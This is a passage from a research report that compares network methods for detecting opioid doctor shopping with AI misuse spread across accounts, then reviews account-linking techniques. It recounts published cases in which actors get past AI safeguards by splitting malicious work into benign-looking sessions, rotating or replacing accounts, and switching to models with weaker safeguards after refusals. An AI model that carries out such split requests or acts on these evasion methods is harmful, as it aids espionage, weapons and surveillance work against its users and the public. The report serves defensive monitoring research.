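Prescriptions fell by only 2.8 per cent, while ties between prescribers fell by 38 per cent. Patients were getting almost as many prescriptions but moving between prescribers much less, as the law's supporters would have hoped. The total number of prescriptions would not have shown this change, but a count of patients with two or more prescribers probably would have, without any network analysis.

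The fall in $S$ means that the 2012 network was closer to its random counterparts. The researchers suggest that this may reflect the law's effectiveness, but they do not claim to have shown causation. They had one month of data from before the law, one month from after it, and no comparison state. The network had also shrunk, which by itself would tend to lower $S$.

### Innocent reasons for a community

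Most people see doctors near where they live, so geography alone will produce communities of prescribers. *Comparing professional communities* tested how closely these communities match geography in Indiana, using a year of insurance claims from 2017 and 2018. It projected the network onto prescribers and used the Leiden algorithm, a common method of community detection, to find twelve communities of between 23 and 2,532 prescribers. These overlapped by 69 per cent with the state's ten public health districts, which are groups of neighbouring counties.

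The other 31 per cent is not necessarily suspicious, because patients cross district boundaries for ordinary reasons. One community centred on Indianapolis was the largest in counties belonging to six different districts, as one would expect around a big city with many specialists. The communities' own boundaries also vary, because the algorithm starts from a random position. When the researchers ran it fifteen times, the results were on average 88 per cent similar, so some prescribers would change community between runs.

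In *Social network analysis for medical narcotics in South Korea*, Kim and Cho (2024) used the country's national database of controlled drugs to build two-mode networks linking patients to hospitals. They included only prescriptions that exceeded official safety standards, but noted that a doctor may have good medical reasons to exceed them. For zolpidem, a sleeping pill, and propofol, an anaesthetic, communities in the networks tended to form within regions. Patients taking appetite suppressants were more likely to visit several places, which Kim and Cho interpret as a higher risk of doctor shopping.

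The networks' modularity scores were very high, at 0.857 for appetite suppressants, 0.967 for propofol and 0.981 for zolpidem. But the zolpidem network had 26,536 patients and hospitals and only 24,036 ties. Each tie can join at most two separate pieces, so the network must have had at least 2,500 pieces. The algorithm found 2,695 communities, most of which were probably just the patients of a single local hospital, with no connection to the rest of the network.

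Doctors who work together or refer patients to each other also share patients. In *Estimating the impact of physician risky-prescribing on the network structure*, Ran, Meara and colleagues (2024) studied doctors in Ohio who treated Medicare patients. They treated a visit to one doctor followed by a visit to another as evidence of a referral, and linked two doctors only if patients had gone in both directions. They also cite earlier findings that doctors in the same organisation are more likely to have professional relationships. These researchers therefore see a link between two doctors as normally a sign of cooperation.

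The study also found that groups of three doctors who all shared patients with each other, and who all prescribed risky drugs or combinations, were more common than chance would predict. The researchers estimated the chance rate by keeping the network fixed and randomly reassigning the doctors' prescribing records 30 times. The result is good evidence that risky prescribers cluster, but it does not explain why. Colleagues may copy each other's habits, and pain specialists may refer patients to other pain specialists.

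Communities also appear in care where drug-seeking is not a plausible explanation. *Healthcare network analysis of patients with diabetes and their physicians* describes a study of hip replacements at 85 hospitals, which found an average of 4.25 communities of doctors per hospital. Hospitals with more communities had fewer readmissions. In Kentucky, dentists had more ties than any other kind of prescriber, mostly for hydrocodone. A patient who goes to an emergency department with a toothache on Sunday and to a dentist on Monday would create such a tie.

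Being well connected may even be a sign that a prescriber gives better care. McClellan, Flottemesch and colleagues (2020), in *Physician networks and potentially inappropriate opioid prescriptions*, identified communities of prescribers in Medicaid records from 2010 to 2015. They measured how central each prescriber was and how much each community centered on a few members. They looked for four kinds of questionable prescribing, adjusting for each prescriber's specialty and mix of patients.

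Patients of more central prescribers were less likely to have repeated problems with high-dose opioids for more than 90 days, overlapping supplies of opioids, or opioids overlapping with benzodiazepines. But greater centrality was associated with 32 per cent higher odds that a prescriber had any case of long-acting opioids being used for short-term pain, and about 3 per cent higher odds of repeated cases. A monitor that treated central prescribers as suspects would therefore often focus on the wrong prescribers.

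### Patients who share prescribers

The largest of these patient studies tested the theory that doctor shoppers end up sharing prescribers with each other, because they either tell each other which doctors prescribe easily or find those doctors independently. If so, they would have a higher PageRank in the patient projection than other patients with as many prescribers.

In *Co-prescription network reveals social dynamics of opioid doctor shopping*, Perry, Yang and colleagues (2019) used commercial insurance claims for 526,914 patients in seven states in and around Appalachia, a region hit especially hard by the opioid crisis. They linked patients who had shared opioid prescribers over nine months and weighted each tie by the number of prescribers shared. They excluded drugs for treating opioid addiction, because a shortage of licensed clinics would have made many patients taking those drugs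 look connected. The average patient had ties to 29 others, and one had ties to 1,178.

The researchers converted PageRank into a percentile and tested whether it predicted four outcomes in each three-month period. They adjusted for the number of prescribers, age, sex, insurance type, cancer and state. The table gives the difference in each outcome associated with a PageRank ten percentile points higher.

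| Outcome | All 526,914 patients | 68,401 patients with more than one prescriber |
|---|---|---|
| Number of opioid prescriptions | 18% higher | 4% higher |
| Odds of a daily dose above 90 mg of morphine or equivalent | 88% higher | 68% higher |
| Odds of overdose | 20% higher | 8% higher |
| Odds of a diagnosis of opioid use disorder | 100% higher | 45% higher |

The right-hand column, which covers patients with several prescribers, is the better test of whether PageRank can find doctor shoppers. The average patient had only 0.59 opioid prescribers in a three-month period, so many had none. In the full sample, PageRank therefore partly separates people who are getting opioids from people who are not, which a monitor would already know. The associations in the right-hand column are smaller, but all four remain statistically significant.

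Perry and colleagues also compared patients with themselves over time. When a patient's PageRank was ten percentile points above their own average, their odds of overdose were 10 per cent higher and their odds of a high dose 27 per cent higher. This comparison rules out explanations based on anything about the patient that stays the same, such as a long-standing illness. But a new injury could still raise both PageRank and dose.

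The study does not show that patients were exchanging information. The researchers had no data on who knew whom, and they acknowledge that doctor shoppers could independently notice the same things about a doctor, such as that the doctor works in a pain clinic. The claims also left out drugs that patients paid for in cash, which is one way to avoid detection.

Some of the same researchers later tested whether projection was distorting the results. *Comparing measures of centrality in bipartite patient-prescriber networks* (Yang, Aronson and colleagues, 2022) points out that a patient with one very busy doctor can have as many ties as a patient with several quiet ones. PageRank may then rank the first patient above the second, when a search for doctor shoppers needs the reverse. This happened to patients 1 and 5 in the example.

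The alternative is to calculate scores on the two-mode network itself. One such method, BiRank, gives every patient and prescriber a score and updates them in turn. A patient's score depends on the scores of their prescribers, and a prescriber's score depends on those of their patients:

$$p_j=\alpha\sum_i\frac{w_{ij}}{\sqrt{k_i k_j}}\,q_i+(1-\alpha)\,p_j^0,\qquad q_i=\beta\sum_j\frac{w_{ij}}{\sqrt{k_i k_j}}\,p_j+(1-\beta)\,q_i^0$$

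Here $p_j$ is the score of patient $j$, $q_i$ is the score of prescriber $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is now the weight of the link between them. Each $k$ is the total weight of one person's links, and dividing by the square roots limits the influence of very busy doctors. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are usually 0.85, and $p_j^0$ and $q_i^0$ are starting scores.

In the five-patient example, with equal starting scores that add up to 1 on each side, patient 4 now comes first with 0.259. Patients 3 and 5 follow with 0.220 and 0.216, and patients 1 and 2 come last with 0.166 each. This order matches the number of prescribers, but BiRank gives different scores to patients 3 and 5, who have two prescribers each.

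Yang and colleagues compared the methods on 245,133 patients and 38,486 prescribers in Appalachia between 2009 and 2012. They tested how well each score predicted an overdose in the following three months, after adjusting for the number of prescribers, the number of other patients who shared those prescribers, and various illnesses. A BiRank score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 28 per cent higher risk of overdose. Two similar two-mode methods gave increases of 22 and 34 per cent. PageRank on the projection gave an increase of 6 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

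The later test was harder than the 2019 study's, so the two results don't necessarily contradict each other. The later test adjusted for the number of other patients who shared a patient's prescribers, which is closely related to PageRank, and the 2019 study did not. It also had only 390 overdoses. A patient's position in the network probably carries information beyond the number of prescribers, but much of what PageRank picks up on a projection is probably whether the patient's doctors are busy.

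The number of prescribers remained a strong predictor of overdose even with the BiRank network score in the model. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of prescribers was associated with a 54 per cent higher risk. Network scores are therefore more useful alongside prescriber counts than in place of them.

### Linked prescribers and pharmacies in Kansas

Rosman and Neill used a network to look for suspicious groups directly. Their Kansas PDMP data covered about 15 million prescriptions from 2014 and 2015. They built a two-mode network of prescribers and pharmacies, linking a prescriber to a pharmacy only if a large enough share of one's prescriptions involved the other. This removed weak connections, which would otherwise have linked almost all of them.

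For each prescriber and pharmacy they calculated ten warning signs, such as the share of prescriptions paid for in cash and the average number of prescribers that the patients used. An algorithm combined these into one measure of how unusual the provider was. The researchers turned this into a $p$-value, the proportion of providers of the same type that were at least as unusual. Starting from the most unusual providers, the method then added neighbours to build the connected group $C$ with the highest score on

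$$F(C)=\max_{\alpha}\;N\left[\frac{N_\alpha}{N}\ln\frac{N_\alpha/N}{\alpha}+\left(1-\frac{N_\alpha}{N}\right)\ln\frac{1-N_\alpha/N}{1-\alpha}\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of providers in the group and $N_\alpha$ is the number with a $p$-value of $\alpha$ or less. Chance alone would put about $\alpha N$ of them below that level. For example, if four out of six connected providers are among the most unusual 5 per cent, where chance predicts 0.3, the group scores at least 8.3. A single provider who is among the most unusual one in a thousand scores only 6.9. A group can therefore stand out even when none of its members is extreme enough to attract attention alone.

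The method found one group of four prescribers in Kansas and two pharmacies, one in Colorado and one in New Jersey. They shared 101 patients and 498 prescriptions in three months. The four prescribers wrote all the prescriptions that the two pharmacies filled for Kansas. In July and August 2014, all four used only one of the pharmacies, and on 3 September prescriptions from all four began going to the other.

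None of the four prescribers ranked in the state's top ten on any of the ten warning signs. When the researchers combined the four into one prescriber, it was at or above the 95th percentile on seven of the ten. One prescriber in twenty reaches that level on any given sign, so the percentiles are less striking than the shared pharmacies and the simultaneous switch.

The pattern appeared again in 2015 under different prescriber and pharmacy identifiers. The new group was in the same postcode areas and had 70 to 74 per cent of the same patients. Rosman and Neill suggest that the people involved may have tried to create new identities. The match was possible because the patients' identifiers had not changed. Recognising a replacement AI account would require something connected to it that stays the same.

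The researchers compared their method with three others, using patients they had held back from the search. Patients of the groups it found averaged the equivalent of 94 milligrams of morphine a day, compared with 19 for all patients, and paid cash for 41 per cent of their prescriptions, compared with 9 per cent. The other methods found much less extreme groups. Because the search had selected groups for high doses and cash payments, these results show that the groups really were unusual, not that they were breaking the law. The researchers had no list of confirmed cases to check against.

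### From association to detection

The researchers in these studies did not know which patients were really doctor shopping, so they could not calculate recall or a false positive rate for individual shoppers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and use overdose as a substitute. They also describe the usual thresholds for multiple provider episodes as having low recall and few false positives, but they could not test this with their data.

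Overdose is an imperfect substitute for doctor shopping. Someone who sells the drugs may never overdose, as Perry and colleagues note, and a patient with one doctor and a legitimate prescription may. Network position by itself would also be a weak predictor of overdose. In the 2019 study, about 0.16 per cent of patients had an overdose in any three-month period, and the odds rose by 20 per cent for every ten percentile points of PageRank. If patients were alike in every other way, flagging the top tenth would catch about 20 per cent of overdoses, compared with 10 per cent for random flagging. About 997 of every 1,000 flagged patients would not overdose in that period.

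This is a rough calculation, and a monitor that combined PageRank with dose and number of prescribers should do better. To find out how much better, investigators who hadn't seen the scores would have to review a random sample of patients, including some the method ranked low, and decide which were doctor shopping. They could then compare the network method with a simple threshold on the same patients. Perry and colleagues recommended that future research compare network measures with traditional ones.

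## How is AI misuse spread over accounts, and which cases resemble doctor shopping?

AI companies have published many cases in which one actor held several accounts. The cases that most resemble doctor shopping are bulk operations, in which the actor makes the same kind of request from hundreds or thousands of accounts and the harm comes from the combined requests. Actors also split tasks into different parts, but the published evidence usually shows those parts in separate sessions (conversations or stretches of work), which may all belong to one account. Only a few cases show different parts in different accounts.

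### Matching the roles

There are two ways to set up the comparison, depending on whether the accounts are all with one company.

When an actor uses several accounts at a single company, the actor is like a patient and each account is like a separate visit. The company is like a clinic that keeps notes on every visit but files them under whatever name the patient gave. The clinic has all the notes it needs to spot a doctor shopper, but it doesn't know which ones belong to the same patient.

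When an actor moves from one AI company to the next, each company is like a prescriber with its own records. This is closer to the original meaning of doctor shopping, but the companies have no shared registry equivalent to a prescription drug monitoring program (PDMP). Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) acknowledges that the company can see only activity on its own Claude models.

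| Doctor shopping | Accounts at one AI company | Accounts at several AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Actor | Actor |
| Visit to another prescriber | Another account | Another company |
| PDMP | Cross-account monitor | None, only occasional tips |
| Name and date of birth | Whatever the company can infer | Whatever the companies can infer and share |

The tips sometimes work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) reports that the company banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that may have been connected to an online scam, after a lead from Meta. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a tip from OpenAI about offenders returning to its platform led Anthropic to an account that was mass-producing political posts in Kenya. But a tip is more like a phone call between two doctors who happen to be worried about the same patient, because it depends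 on someone having already noticed something.

The more serious difference, shown in the last row of the table, is that pharmacy records include the patient's name, while an AI company has to infer which accounts belong to the same actor from evidence such as shared devices and payment details. Until it does, an actor with 3,500 accounts looks like 3,500 customers, and the company can't even count accounts per actor, which is the equivalent of counting prescribers per patient.

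### Doses add up, but the parts of a task may not

Suppose a patient gets $d_i$ milligrams of an opioid a day from prescriber $i$. The total is

$$D=\sum_i d_i$$

and the danger rises with $D$. If four prescribers each supply 30 milligrams, the patient has 120. A monitor that has linked only three of the four records finds 90, which is too low but still informative.

Now suppose a harmful project needs $K$ different parts, and let $x_k$ be 1 if the actor has obtained part $k$ and 0 if not. In the purest case, the project works only if

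$$C=\prod_{k=1}^{K}x_k=1$$

Linking two of the three accounts reveals only parts A and B. If many people need both for ordinary reasons, finding them together is very weak evidence of misuse. Detection also requires knowing that A, B and C are dangerous together. Medicine has a mild version of this problem, since an opioid taken with a benzodiazepine is riskier than either drug alone, but that pair is already known and software can check for it.

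Refusing a single request also helps the defender more when harm follows the product formula than when it follows the sum. A patient refused one of the four prescriptions still has 90 milligrams, but an actor refused part C has a project that does not work, unless C is available elsewhere. Real projects fall between the two formulas. Someone with most of a piece of malicious software already has something useful, and each further feature makes it a little more harmful.

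### The same kind of request through thousands of accounts

The largest documented campaigns are attempts to copy AI models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic does not allow other companies to distil Claude without authorisation, and it does not offer Claude in China. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic attributes unauthorised campaigns to seven Chinese AI developers and gives the number of accounts used for four of them.

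| Developer | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Busiest day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | About 850 |
| Zhipu | 10 days in June 2026 | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

The last column is a simple division, and it assumes that every account was active throughout and that these accounts carried all the exchanges. (Zhipu's figure covers only the exchanges in which it cleaned up copied reasoning for training. Anthropic attributes more than 3 million to it over the same ten days.)

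The totals over longer periods are much higher. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July 2026, and more than 23 million by Moonshot. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, reported a combined total of over 16 million exchanges by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax through about 24,000 accounts.

These campaigns were clearly split across accounts, and they resemble doctor shopping because the exchanges are similar enough to be counted together. They also show why flagging individual accounts as outliers is unreliable, since Moonshot's accounts stand out only after somebody has grouped them. An account that sends 850 requests a day is unusual for a person but not for a business whose software uses Claude, and six a day is unremarkable for anybody.

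The requests also differed in content. Each of Alibaba's requests included the same instruction, which made Claude write out its reasoning, so a per-account safeguard had something to recognise. In the ten days shown, Moonshot was forwarding its own customers' questions to Claude and presenting the answers as the work of its own model, Kimi. Many of those questions would have been harmless. Moonshot kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

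When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Banning an account achieves little if the actor has thousands more, whereas a doctor who turns away a suspected shopper makes the next prescription harder to get. Anthropic therefore tries to attribute the activity to an organisation before it acts, instead of banning the accounts one by one.

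A much smaller operation followed the same pattern. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news in fixed batches, each with 15 headlines and three full stories. Anthropic found at least 1,500 headlines, or about 100 batches, which averages three or four per account. The harm again came from repetition, but a check on any one account could have caught the operation, because the actor's messages called the output "fake news".

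### Different parts in different sessions

The espionage operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is probably the best-known case of a divided task. The company attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which tried to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded a few times. The group built software that divided each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate by themselves, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. The software kept track of the whole attack and combined the results from many sessions.

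Anthropic banned accounts over the following ten days as it identified them, but its report does not say which jobs ran on which accounts. The evidence therefore shows that the work was split across sessions and copies of the model, but not that it was split across accounts. Anthropic eventually detected the attack because it was sustained, which suggests that looking at activity over a longer period can work even when each job passes inspection.

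In an August 2026 study, Cisco's security research group, Cisco Talos, found the same method in logs that AI programming tools had left on attackers' computers. Splitting risky work across sessions and files was one of several effective ways around the models' safeguards. One toolkit, called Hephaestus, used more than a dozen AI agents with separate roles, none of which had the whole objective. Its operators broke into a series of organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that the models had objected. These findings don't show that attackers split the work across accounts.

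A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Here too, Anthropic describes work split between sessions, so that no single session revealed the group's full intent. The group gave several copies of Claude different roles, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all, and the group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success.

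Misuse spread over several sessions in one account needs a different remedy from misuse split across accounts. The company can already link one account's sessions, so a better check of that account might be enough. The case is like a patient returning to the same doctor, who hasn't looked at the notes.

### Different parts in different accounts

Anthropic's closest example of a split campaign is an Iranian actor who built tools for spying on people inside Iran. The actor used free accounts registered to 16 organisations, each with a single operator, and broke projects into web-development requests that were each benign on their own. Claude refused nine out of ten direct requests that were openly malicious, but the safeguards were less consistent when the actor spread the work over later, smaller sessions. The case involves many accounts and a divided task, but Anthropic says only that the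 work was divided between sessions and does not show that each account handled a different part.

In a case that OpenAI called "Peer Review", the work was more clearly divided between accounts. Several ChatGPT accounts, probably operated from China, wrote sales material for a tool that supposedly monitored social media for protests in the West and reported them to the Chinese security services. A separate account debugged code that seemed intended to run the tool. Someone who saw only the code would have had less reason to suspect its purpose than someone who had also read the sales material.

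In another of Anthropic's cases, two units linked to Iranian security agencies operated 16 accounts between them. One unit analysed social media posts and built the front end of a surveillance database. The other wrote tools for collecting people's identities, including a malicious browser extension. Both units' work fed the same central system. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but complied with many requests for software.

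In both cases, the work may have been split because colleagues or offices with different jobs had different accounts. Neither case looks like a plan to hide a task by dividing it. But a per-account safeguard still covers only one person's share of the work, so a monitor designed to detect only deliberate concealment could miss this kind of case.

The public evidence is often too limited to show how misuse was divided among accounts, or whether it resembles doctor shopping. OpenAI's *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025) describes a small network of accounts that wrote posts for fake journalists, polished letters to a US senator, asked basic questions about hacking tools and translated messages meant to extract information from strangers. It does not say which accounts did which of these tasks.

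Holding several accounts does not make somebody a doctor shopper. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were developing an attack drone swarm. Eight of the nine had done only ordinary freelance work, so finding them helped to identify the group but revealed nothing more about the weapon work. A monitor that treated every account in a cluster as evidence of a divided task would have been wrong about those eight.

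### Going to another company

Some actors use models from several AI companies at once. A Chinese app studio described in Anthropic's September report ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as real people. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 users. A smaller model from another provider suggested replies for the studio's human staff, and an image-editing model produced profile pictures.

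The fraud was not visible in any single exchange, because the instructions given to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-playing app. The work was split among providers partly because Claude did not generate images, but the split also meant that each provider could see only its own part.

Other actors switch companies because they have met a refusal, which is closer to the everyday idea of a patient trying one doctor after another. Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model after the safeguards got in the way, and its employees switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. Cisco Talos describes someone who wanted to attack apps on the messaging service Telegram, met resistance from one model and used an uncensored one to do the work instead. If the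 replacement runs on the actor's own computer, no company has a record of what happens next, just as a PDMP has no record of what a patient gets from a pharmacy outside it.

### Replacement accounts

An actor can also use accounts one after another, continuing the same work in each new one. OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking actor who used ChatGPT to develop Windows malware. The actor used each account for one conversation about one improvement to the code, then abandoned the account and opened another.

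This is the strongest published example of an actor splitting work across accounts as part of their usual method. One conversation was about a failing web request, which could have come from any programmer. Another was about changing the settings of Windows' built-in antivirus software, which is more suspicious. The tasks differed, but the accounts all contributed to the same program, and each task made it slightly more capable.

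OpenAI says that its large-scale process for detecting cyber abuse found the activity despite these precautions. The company banned the accounts and worked with the site that hosted the software to remove it. It saw no evidence that the software had been widely distributed. OpenAI does not say whether it first noticed one suspicious conversation and traced the others, or recognised them as a group.

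The other well-documented second account belonged to an attacker who killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI admitted that she had evaded a ban by using a second ChatGPT account, as AP reported in *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president for global policy, gave the details in a letter to Canada's AI minister.

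OpenAI had banned the attacker's original account in June 2025, after an automated system detected it and a person reviewed it. The company decided at the time that the evidence of a credible and imminent plan was not strong enough to justify telling the police. It had a system for detecting people who open new accounts after a ban, but it discovered the attacker's second account only after the attacker's name had become public.

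The name presumably allowed OpenAI to search by person, as a PDMP does, but by then it was too late to prevent the attack. O'Leary does not describe what the attacker did with the second account, so the case shows that a link between accounts was missed, but not that a task was divided between them. Linking accounts is also only part of the problem, since O'Leary says that under the company's revised rules it would have referred even the first account to the police.

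### Many people behind one account

A reseller relay creates the reverse problem, because many users share one account. One account in Anthropic's biology cases looked like a single user but served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer used Claude for about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The work had legitimate uses, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in these cases intended harm.

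An account shared by many actors is not a split campaign, but it can create a false suspect, like the single patient name that Californian rehabilitation centres may have used. A monitor might find requests for A, B and C in the account's history and infer a plan, when three strangers had each made one of the requests.

A relay can also hide a real campaign by spreading one customer's requests over several of its accounts, which separates the requests and mixes them with other people's work. In another biology case, a platform served dozens of life-science researchers from regions where Anthropic does not offer Claude, and its developers built a way to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Customers would not have needed to know which company's model was answering. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days.

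An actor can also spread its requests over many accounts that other actors share. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's pools, for example, also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A monitor needs to work out which requests in such an account belong together, because attributing the whole account to any one company would be wrong.

Stolen access raises the same difficulty, but with an innocent party involved. A French-speaking hacker attacked European political organisations using keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and the malicious requests were mixed with those of each key's rightful owner. Flagging such an account would be correct in that it carried malicious requests, but the account holder would be a victim of the theft.

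### How the companies found these cases

Published cases can't show how common each pattern is, because they include only those that companies caught and chose to describe. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and that it selected them for being notable and novel.

How investigators found the cases also affects which patterns appear. Bulk copying leaves millions of similar exchanges. Iranian propagandists who had hidden their location repeatedly told Claude where they worked. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes malware developers whom the company linked to Russian-speaking criminal groups because they had posted evidence of their activities on Telegram. An actor who makes one ordinary request from each of three accounts, and says nothing revealing, leaves much less evidence.

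In one exception, Anthropic linked a group of people working for an exiled Iranian opposition movement even though they shared no account infrastructure and showed no visible sign of coordination. The campaign still left traces, because the people involved used the same AI agent platform and followed the same playbook.

Incomplete linkage can also make a split campaign look simpler than it is. If an actor uses three accounts and the company finds only one, it records the case as misuse by a single account. If the company finds all three but has no evidence of which account did what, it records a cluster with several workstreams. Clear splits across accounts may therefore be scarce in the record because they are rare or because companies are bad at recognising them.

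Talos provides a partial check on the AI companies' reports because its evidence did not depend on a company noticing anything. Its sample has its own bias, towards attackers careless enough to leave their logs where researchers could find them. The logs support the companies' reports that attackers divide work between sessions and that this is effective, but they don't establish how often attackers divide it between accounts.

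## Can accounts be linked by shared devices, payments and timing?

AI accounts without reliable names can still be linked by other records they share. Two accounts may pay with the same card, be used on the same device, connect from the same IP address or sign up within minutes of each other. Social media companies have used overlaps like these for more than a decade, and have caught very large groups of fake accounts with few mistakes. That success is much weaker evidence that the method works on small groups, and a misuse campaign split across accounts may need only three.

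### Why a rare attribute counts for more

The network method can also be applied to accounts, linking them by shared attributes such as cards, devices and addresses, as it links patients by shared prescribers. But simply counting shared attributes would be a serious mistake, because two accounts with the same card are probably related, while two on the same university network probably aren't.

The usual correction is to weight each attribute by its rarity. If $N$ is the number of accounts, $n_j$ is the number that have attribute $j$, and $b_{aj}$ is 1 if account $a$ has it and 0 otherwise, the weight of the tie between accounts $a$ and $b$ is

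$$w_{ab}=\sum_j b_{aj}\,b_{bj}\,\ln\frac{N}{n_j}$$

The table applies this to an invented company with a million accounts.

| Shared attribute | Accounts that have it ($n$) | $N/n$ | Weight, $\ln(N/n)$ | Ties it creates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device | 2 | 500,000 | 13.1 | 1 |
| Payment card | 3 | 333,333 | 12.7 | 3 |
| Office network | 400 | 2,500 | 7.8 | 79,800 |
| Large shared network | 50,000 | 20 | 3.0 | 1.25 billion |

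Without weights, the 1.25 billion ties from the large network would bury the three from the card.

Probability theory justifies the logarithm. Suppose accounts with the same owner always share a card. A stranger's account would have this particular card with a probability of about $n/N$, or three in a million, so finding the card on both accounts multiplies the odds of a common owner by about $N/n$. Taking logarithms lets the analyst add the evidence from several attributes instead of multiplying it.

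Even with a factor of 333,333, a shared card isn't enough to show that two accounts have the same owner. If only one of the 999,999 other accounts has the same owner as a given account, the odds against any particular pair start at about a million to one, and the shared card reduces them to three to one against. A shared device as well would make the odds about 167,000 to one in favour if the two pieces of evidence were independent, but often they aren't, since a family may share both a tablet and a card.

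The formula gives too much weight to shared sign-up times. If the million accounts registered evenly over two years, each ten-minute slot would contain nine or ten of them, and sharing a slot would score 11.6, nearly as much as sharing a card. But every innocent account would share its slot with about nine others. The score is too high because the formula assumes that one owner's accounts always share the attribute. If they share a slot only one time in 100, the factor $N/n$ should be 100 times smaller, which lowers the score by 4.6.

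After weighting the ties, the analyst drops the weak ones and looks for communities among the rest. Suppose accounts 1, 2 and 3 share a card, accounts 3 and 4 share a device, and accounts 4 and 5 share only a large network. Dropping every tie weighted below 10 leaves the first four accounts in one cluster. Accounts 1 and 4 have nothing in common, but account 3 connects them. Chains like this can expose an actor who never uses one card for every account, but a single wrong tie can also merge the accounts of two strangers.

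### Accounts that act in step

Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, describe SynchroTrap, a system that Facebook and Instagram used to find accounts acting at about the same time. It treats each action as an account, a time and a "constraint". The constraint is either something the attacker has in limited supply, such as network addresses, or something the attacker wants to promote, such as a page. Two actions match if they have the same constraint and happen close together, for example within an hour. The similarity of accounts $i$ and $j$ is the share of their actions that match,

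$$\mathrm{Sim}(i,j)=\frac{|A_i\cap A_j|}{|A_i\cup A_j|}$$

where $A_i$ is the set of actions by account $i$. If two accounts each log in ten times in a week and eight of those logins match, their similarity is 8/12, or 0.67. SynchroTrap ties together the pairs above a threshold, and each connected group becomes an account cluster.

The results below are for August 2013. Facebook's security staff estimated precision, the share of flagged accounts that were malicious, by inspecting random samples.

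| Action | What had to match, besides time | Campaigns | Accounts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking pages | Page | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Following Instagram users | User followed | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| Logging in | Network address | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |
| Installing apps | App | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
| Uploading photos | Network address | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |

These percentages imply about 9,000 wrongly flagged accounts in the month. Facebook alone had more than 600 million daily users, so the false positive rate was tiny. SynchroTrap clearly added a lot, since Facebook's other detectors had missed about 1.9 million of the 2.2 million accounts (two of the five actions had no dedicated detector before). Its recall is unknown because nobody could count the accounts that every detector missed.

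The login row is the most relevant to AI companies because almost every online service has logins, and the match did not depend on the accounts posting or promoting the same thing. Three accounts asking for different parts of a project could still log in from the same address at the same times.

They would not have shown up in SynchroTrap's results, though. The system discarded small clusters to avoid flagging innocent people. Facebook's security team set the minimum at 200 accounts because almost all the users in larger clusters turned out to be malicious. The high precision therefore applies to campaigns with hundreds or thousands of accounts. The producer of fake political news in Bangladesh, who used 29 accounts, would have fallen well below the minimum.

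A cluster also shows that the accounts are under common control, but not necessarily that they have the same owner. Of the malicious accounts that SynchroTrap detected installing apps, 64 per cent belonged to real users whom attackers had tricked or infected with malware. Closing every account in such a cluster would punish many victims.

### Coordination networks and their accuracy

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a general method. An investigator picks a trace that independent people would be unlikely to share, uses it to link accounts into a network, and looks for clusters among the stronger links. The paper tests this method on Twitter with five kinds of trace.

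Some traces are suspicious when shared because two accounts seldom have a good reason to share them. For example, Twitter let users change their handles, the names that begin with @, so one account could take a handle that another had used. The researchers found 7,879 accounts that had shared handles, including 23 that took the same handle within five days. For AI accounts, the closest equivalent is probably a shared payment card.

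Timing is a much noisier signal. Pacheco and colleagues looked for groups promoting cryptocurrencies by linking accounts that posted in the same 30-minute slots. They ignored accounts with fewer than eight posts and kept only the strongest 0.5 per cent of links. Many of the resulting clusters still had nothing to do with cryptocurrencies. The dense ones turned out to be spam or coordinated advertising, so timing had correctly identified accounts that were working together, but not their purpose.

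Accounts can also look linked because their owners use the same software. On one day before the 2018 US midterm elections, the largest cluster of accounts posting identical sequences of hashtags had 404 members. All had posted through Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted on its users' behalf in favour of stricter gun control. The posts were coordinated, but the accounts may well have belonged to 404 different people. Unrelated customers of an AI company could form a similar cluster by running the same program.

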